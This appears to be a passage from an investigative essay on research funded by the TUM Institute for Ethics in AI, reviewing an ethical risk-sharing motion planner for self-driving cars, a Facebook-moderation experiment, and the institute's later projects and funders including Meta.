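Self-driving cars often have to decide how much room to leave a cyclist, which slightly raises or lowers somebody's chance of getting hurt. They rarely face a choice like the trolley problem, where debates about their ethics often begin. In that problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software meant to share out the small risks of everyday driving fairly. Geisslinger and Lienkamp worked at TUM's Institute of Automotive Technology, and Poszler at the IEAI. Their definition of risk comes from an earlier article they wrote with Lütge and another colleague.

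The software generates many possible paths for the next few moments and calculates what each would mean for every road user nearby. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will move and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0, where nobody is hurt, to 1, the worst possible injury. To estimate it, the software first works out how abruptly a crash would change the velocity of each party:

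Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties, v_A and v_B are their speeds, and α is the angle at which they collide. The lighter party's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist weighing 100 kg with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 32 km/h, the cyclist's velocity changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. A second formula, fitted to American crash records, gives the probability of a serious injury based on this change in velocity and the point of impact. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

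The software then sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every alternative is as bad or worse. It compares the remaining paths by comfort, progress towards the destination and risk. Four principles determine the penalty for risk. The Bayes principle favours the lowest average risk for everyone involved, while the equality principle favours small differences between people's risks. The maximin principle, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, is meant to limit the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The software multiplies each principle's penalty by a weight and combines the results into a single number.

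*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), the dissertation that came out of the project, illustrates the problem with a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Keeping to the cyclist's side puts more of the risk on the cyclist, while moving towards the truck puts more of it on the car's passengers. The table compares the two paths using invented numbers and leaves out the truck driver, whom a collision would barely hurt.

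| | Path near the cyclist | Path near the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 1.2% × 0.5 = 0.006 |
| Risk to the car's passengers | 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.001 | 3% × 0.2 = 0.006 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 0.0055 | 0.0060 |
| Difference in risk (equality) | 0.009 | 0 |
| Greatest possible harm (maximin) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A car that minimized only its passengers' risk would stay near the cyclist. The Bayes principle narrowly favors the same path, because the average risk is slightly lower there. The equality principle clearly favors the path near the truck, and the two paths tie under the maximin principle. If the Bayes and equality principles have equal weight, the path near the truck is better by 0.006 to 0.0145. The path near the cyclist would be better only if the Bayes principle had more than 18 times the weight of the equality principle.

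Geisslinger and colleagues tested the software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared this ethical version with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Most of the risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish versions both did better than the standard one. The ethical version left the car's passengers with about the same risk as the selfish version, but put other road users at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

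This is a good result, but the ethical version was designed to reduce the same calculated risk that the comparison measured. The advantage was less clear in the simulated crashes, which are a somewhat tougher test. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also didn't test the responsibility principle, because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car.

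Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the ethical side of the work. As Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the software takes some principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose one another in certain situations. The invented example above contains such a conflict. The conflict need not be a defect, since the software exists to weigh competing claims, but the choice of weights then settles the hardest ethical question. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and left the real choice to a future social consensus. For his dissertation, Geisslinger surveyed people's preferences and derived weights from the answers. A survey is a reasonable start, but the cars will also affect road users who did not take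 part in it.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the TUM software estimates risk only from the car's point of view. It may rate overtaking through another driver's blind spot as safe, even though that driver doesn't know where the car is. They also say that the software ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This objection is weaker than the first because it seems inconsistent with the harm formula, which assigns a bigger jolt to the lighter party and treats cyclists differently from people in cars.

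In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a car that considered only its own perspective with one that balanced it against everyone else's. The second car accepted 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk for itself, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. They did not run the TUM software, so these figures don't show how much the same change would improve it. But they used the prediction network that the TUM software relies on, and found that it often made physically impossible predictions and was too confident about them. They replaced the worst of these with a simpler calculation. If the same errors occurred in the TUM simulations, some of the collision probabilities there were wrong too.

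TUM planned to use the software on real roads in a research vehicle called EDGAR, and published the code so that anyone could inspect it. None of this work shows any sign of Facebook's interests. The article acknowledges financial support from the IEAI and adds that its opinions are not necessarily those of the IEAI "or its partners", but it doesn't name any partner or mention that Facebook was the institute's founding donor.

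### Moderating a Facebook group

The Max Planck Institute's *Anna Baumert and Julia Sasse receive grant for interdisciplinary research on ethics* announced the second project, for which the newly founded IEAI gave the psychologist Anna Baumert a three-year grant. She was to work with Sasse and Jens Grossklags, TUM's professor of cyber trust, on "personalized AI-based interventions" against people who break social norms online. The team wanted to compare the effects of intervention by AI and by humans, and to study whether it is ethical to tailor the AI's messages to the individual and how to build such a system. This is probably the same project as the first-round one on automated messages to people who spread fake news, since the plans are very similar.

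*Breaking the Silence* (Sasse and Grossklags, 2023) reports an experiment that seems to belong to this project, judging by its authors and their thanks to the IEAI for support. They asked 839 German speakers to imagine joining a Facebook group for residents of their town. The participants saw three invented posts, two of them by women. One woman was a student looking for a room, and a man had replied with a suggestive chat-up line. The other was a mother looking for a nanny, and another man had called her uncaring for it.

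The group moderator's response varied at random. The moderator had either deleted the sexist comments or left them up, and had either reprimanded the men publicly, contacted them privately or said nothing to them, which made six combinations. Participants always knew when a comment had been deleted. Afterwards they rated how common and accepted sexism seemed in the group, how safe they felt, whether they would take part in discussions and how fair the moderation was.

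Deleting the comments made sexism seem less common, lowering the average rating from 3.37 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. It also made participants feel safer and more willing to join in, whether or not the moderator had reprimanded anyone. When the comments stayed up, women felt less safe than men. A public reprimand then raised feelings of safety by 0.83 standard deviations compared with doing nothing, and private contact raised them by 0.53. Both women and men thought a reprimand fairer when they could read the offending comment. Sasse and Grossklags suggest that people want to judge an offence for themselves before they accept the punishment.

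The experiment was large, and the two researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. But participants only saw one page of an imaginary group and said what they would do, so the experiment did not measure actual behaviour. The moderator was a person called Alex, so it also did not test how AI compares with human moderators, which was the project's main question.

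Facebook could use these results. Simple deletion, which Sasse and Grossklags describe as a "cheap" form of moderation, worked about as well as more laborious methods. They also mention other research in which people found unexplained deletion more transparent when a machine did it, and suggest that automation might therefore make deletion seem fairer. Some of their conclusions are less convenient for the company. They recommend telling users whenever a moderator has deleted something, so that a platform can't create the illusion that it is free of sexism. They also found every form of moderation better than none, so their results don't justify leaving abuse up.

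The experiment does not examine whether Facebook's design encourages such comments or shows them to more people. It therefore fits the pattern that worries Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in which research focuses on users rather than platforms. A single experiment can't show that funding caused this focus, and how people react to moderation is a natural subject for psychologists. The article's acknowledgements, like those in the driving article, name the IEAI but not Facebook. The omission matters more here because the experiment is set in a Facebook group and the article offers advice to social media platforms. A count of company funding based only on acknowledgements, like the one by Gnewuch and Ruas, would miss this link.

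Related work in the same circle was more critical of the platforms. In *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, a TUM dissertation that Baumert and Grossklags examined, Cypris (2024) argues that social media companies rely too heavily on deleting hate speech, and names Meta as one example. He writes that moderators can't keep up with the volume, automated systems make too many mistakes, and deletion may just drive users to other platforms. In a two-week experiment in a mock forum, three shorter experiments and a field study on Twitter, he found that openly contradicting hate speech encouraged bystanders to speak up and could reduce further abuse. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Baumert, Sasse and Grossklags but does not mention the IEAI, so the dissertation may not count as the institute's work.

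### The other projects

The institute's later research had less to do with Facebook's business. In a new round of grants, the IEAI awarded more than €1.3 million over three years to seven projects. One team was to design a tool for assessing the risks of AI in education. Another studied how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, develop behaviour and norms of their own. The rest dealt with legal technology, mining, smart cities, tradeable permits for travel and how technology shapes human behaviour. The round brought in 15 new lead researchers from TUM and partners from Ulm, Paris and Harvard.

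The average grant was about €190,000, half the size of those in the first round. Smaller grants let the institute support more people, but they make each team more dependent on other funding.

IEAI's *Current Research Projects* (2024) lists all seven among 15 projects. None of the 15 titles mentions Facebook or Meta. Two projects concern the company's field. One studies how outrage spreads on social media and how to limit it, and the other studies how online manipulation might affect life offline. Either could produce findings that Meta would dislike, particularly if the researchers examine the role of the platforms' own systems.

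In April 2024, the institute listed no project openly devoted to Meta, its founding donor, although the company would have been an obvious subject for an institute that studies the ethics of AI. The absence of Meta's name from the titles isn't suspicious in itself, because they don't mention any other company. Titles are also a crude test of what a project covers. *Breaking the Silence* doesn't mention a company in its title, but its participants read posts from an imaginary Facebook group. The list also leaves out finished projects and is too old to cover what the institute's researchers published in 2025 and 2026.

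### Host, partners and money

After TUM replaced the MCTS in 2021, the institute became part of the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, which the 2024 project list names as its host. The institute has continued beyond the five years of funding that Facebook promised. The site menu on IEAI's *Subscription/Registration Confirmation* (2025) lists a Responsible AI Forum for 2026, after earlier ones in 2021 and 2023.

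In May 2020 TUM launched AI4EO, a laboratory that applies AI to satellite data on cities, food supplies and natural disasters. It had up to €5 million in funding, and its partners included the German Aerospace Center. The institute later listed AI4EO among its projects. The funding was close to the total Facebook gave, but the university as a whole led the laboratory, and the money was not simply the institute's to spend. The IEAI also gained the support of the Japanese technology company Fujitsu.

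By March 2026 the IEAI was describing its funders as companies, research funding agencies, TUM and the Bavarian government. Its list of "past and current supporters and partners" included Meta, Fujitsu, IBM, the insurer Munich Re and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The public bodies on the list were the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme and the German research ministry. The list also included the engineers' association IEEE and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana.

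This is a much broader funding base than the institute had in 2019. Public money makes it easier to do research that no company would choose to pay for. But several of the newer partners have their own interests in AI ethics. IBM sells AI systems, and TÜV SÜD makes its money from testing and certification, which the institute has studied since its first round of projects. These companies' interests may differ from Meta's, so their support can weaken any one donor's influence while still keeping the institute close to industry.

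The list mixes past and current supporters and gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether Facebook paid the full $7.5 million, whether Meta gave more after the five years, or how much of the institute's income came from the company. IEAI's *Annual Reports* go back to 2020, and the one for 2021 calls the institute a "trusted partner". Given the institute's history, a table of what each supporter paid each year would be the most useful thing in such reports.

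The first round of grants and the seven later projects together came to about €3.6 million, not counting the institute's own staff and events. That is roughly €2.3 million more than Facebook's first instalment. Facebook may well have kept paying, since it had promised more than enough to cover the difference, but other funders could have supplied part of it.

Facebook's reported veto over a new director presumably lost its force once the payments ended. The 2026 description of the institute doesn't name a director. If Lütge has left, the date of his departure would help show whether TUM still needed Facebook's permission to replace him.
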